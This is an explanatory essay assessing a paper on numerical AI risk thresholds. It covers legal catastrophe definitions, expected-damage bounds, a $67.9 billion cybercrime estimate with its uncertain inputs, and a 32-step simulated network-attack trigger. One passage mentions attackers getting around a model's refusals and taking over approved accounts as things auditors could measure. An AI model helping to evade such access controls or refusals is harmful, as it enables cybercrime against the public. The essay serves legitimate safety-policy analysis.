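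Legal definitions of catastrophe don't supply a maximum either. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, two laws on advanced AI models, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, define catastrophic risk in terms of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. These figures are minimums, so if an event above the casualty threshold has a probability of 0.001, expected casualties are at least 0.05 (0.001 × 50). The threshold doesn't give an upper limit, because the event could harm 51 people or 5 million.

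A limit on expected damage also limits the probability of reaching a given damage threshold. By Markov's inequality, the probability that damage is at least x is at most the expected damage divided by x. If expected damage is at most $10 million per year, the probability of a year with $1 billion or more in damage is at most 1%.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* uses the mean harm per successful attack instead of a maximum. This is valid because expected damage depends on mean severity, but a few huge events can dominate the mean. Suppose one successful attack in 10,000 costs $10 billion and the others cost $50,000 on average. The mean is then about $1.05 million. A record of 1,000 past attacks has a 90% chance of including none of the $10 billion attacks, in which case its mean would be about $50,000, 21 times lower than the true mean.

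### Explicit numbers and the guesses behind them

Koessler and colleagues give several reasons for stating risk thresholds in numbers. Measuring different dangers in the same unit, such as expected deaths, makes it easier to direct safety resources to where they reduce harm the most. A company that commits to a number in advance will also find it harder to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. And the number concerns harm to the public, whereas a list of dangerous abilities may include some that turn out to be harmless.

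A numerical estimate can also show what to measure next. The *Harmonizing* paper estimates that public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) would add $67.9 billion a year in cybercrime damage. To keep the increase below $1 billion a year, access controls would have to reduce exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access. An auditor could then measure how often attackers pass identity checks, take over approved accounts or get around the model's refusals.

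But most of the inputs are guesses, as the paper acknowledges. The estimate starts from $500 billion in annual cybercrime damage (90% confidence interval $100 billion to $1 trillion). The split between types of attack, the increase due to AI and the effect of access controls are the paper's own judgements. The comparison with $1 billion is also rough, because in SB 53 that figure applies to a single incident, while the estimate is an annual total made up mostly of smaller crimes.

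The paper's most confident claim is that public access would add more than $1 billion a year wherever the starting figure falls in its range. The increase scales with that figure, so it would be between about $14 billion and $136 billion. The paper also considers a case where defenders use AI to cancel out the whole increase from less skilled attackers, which would leave $18.25 billion.

If both adjustments are needed, a starting figure of $100 billion falls to $3.65 billion. The claim would then fail if the other guesses together were too high by a factor of four, which is not a large error for quantities that nobody has measured. The calculation is a strong reason to measure them, but a much weaker reason for any particular decision about release.

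The paper finds too little evidence to propose a numerical limit for biological weapons. It assigns no values to the number of attempts or the harm per attack, and there are no agreed tests of how much AI helps with some later steps, such as preparing a biological agent for release. Koessler and colleagues add that a threshold may give companies an incentive to produce low estimates. This incentive would presumably be strongest where there is little evidence to contradict a low estimate.

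Under the paper's minimum trigger for cyber risk, a company would have to add safeguards once its model can complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network within a fixed computing budget. This trigger doesn't depend on the dollar figures. No model had completed the attack before 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts, and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. Other testers can repeat this measurement, so it is a better basis for a shared rule than the damage estimate.

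The proposed statistical rule needs work, however, because one lucky run can still set off the trigger, even though the rule is meant to prevent this. The trigger applies only when the lower confidence limit on the success rate is above zero, but with the method the paper specifies, a single success is enough. If the limit had to exceed 1%, for example, the trigger would require at least two successes in ten attempts.
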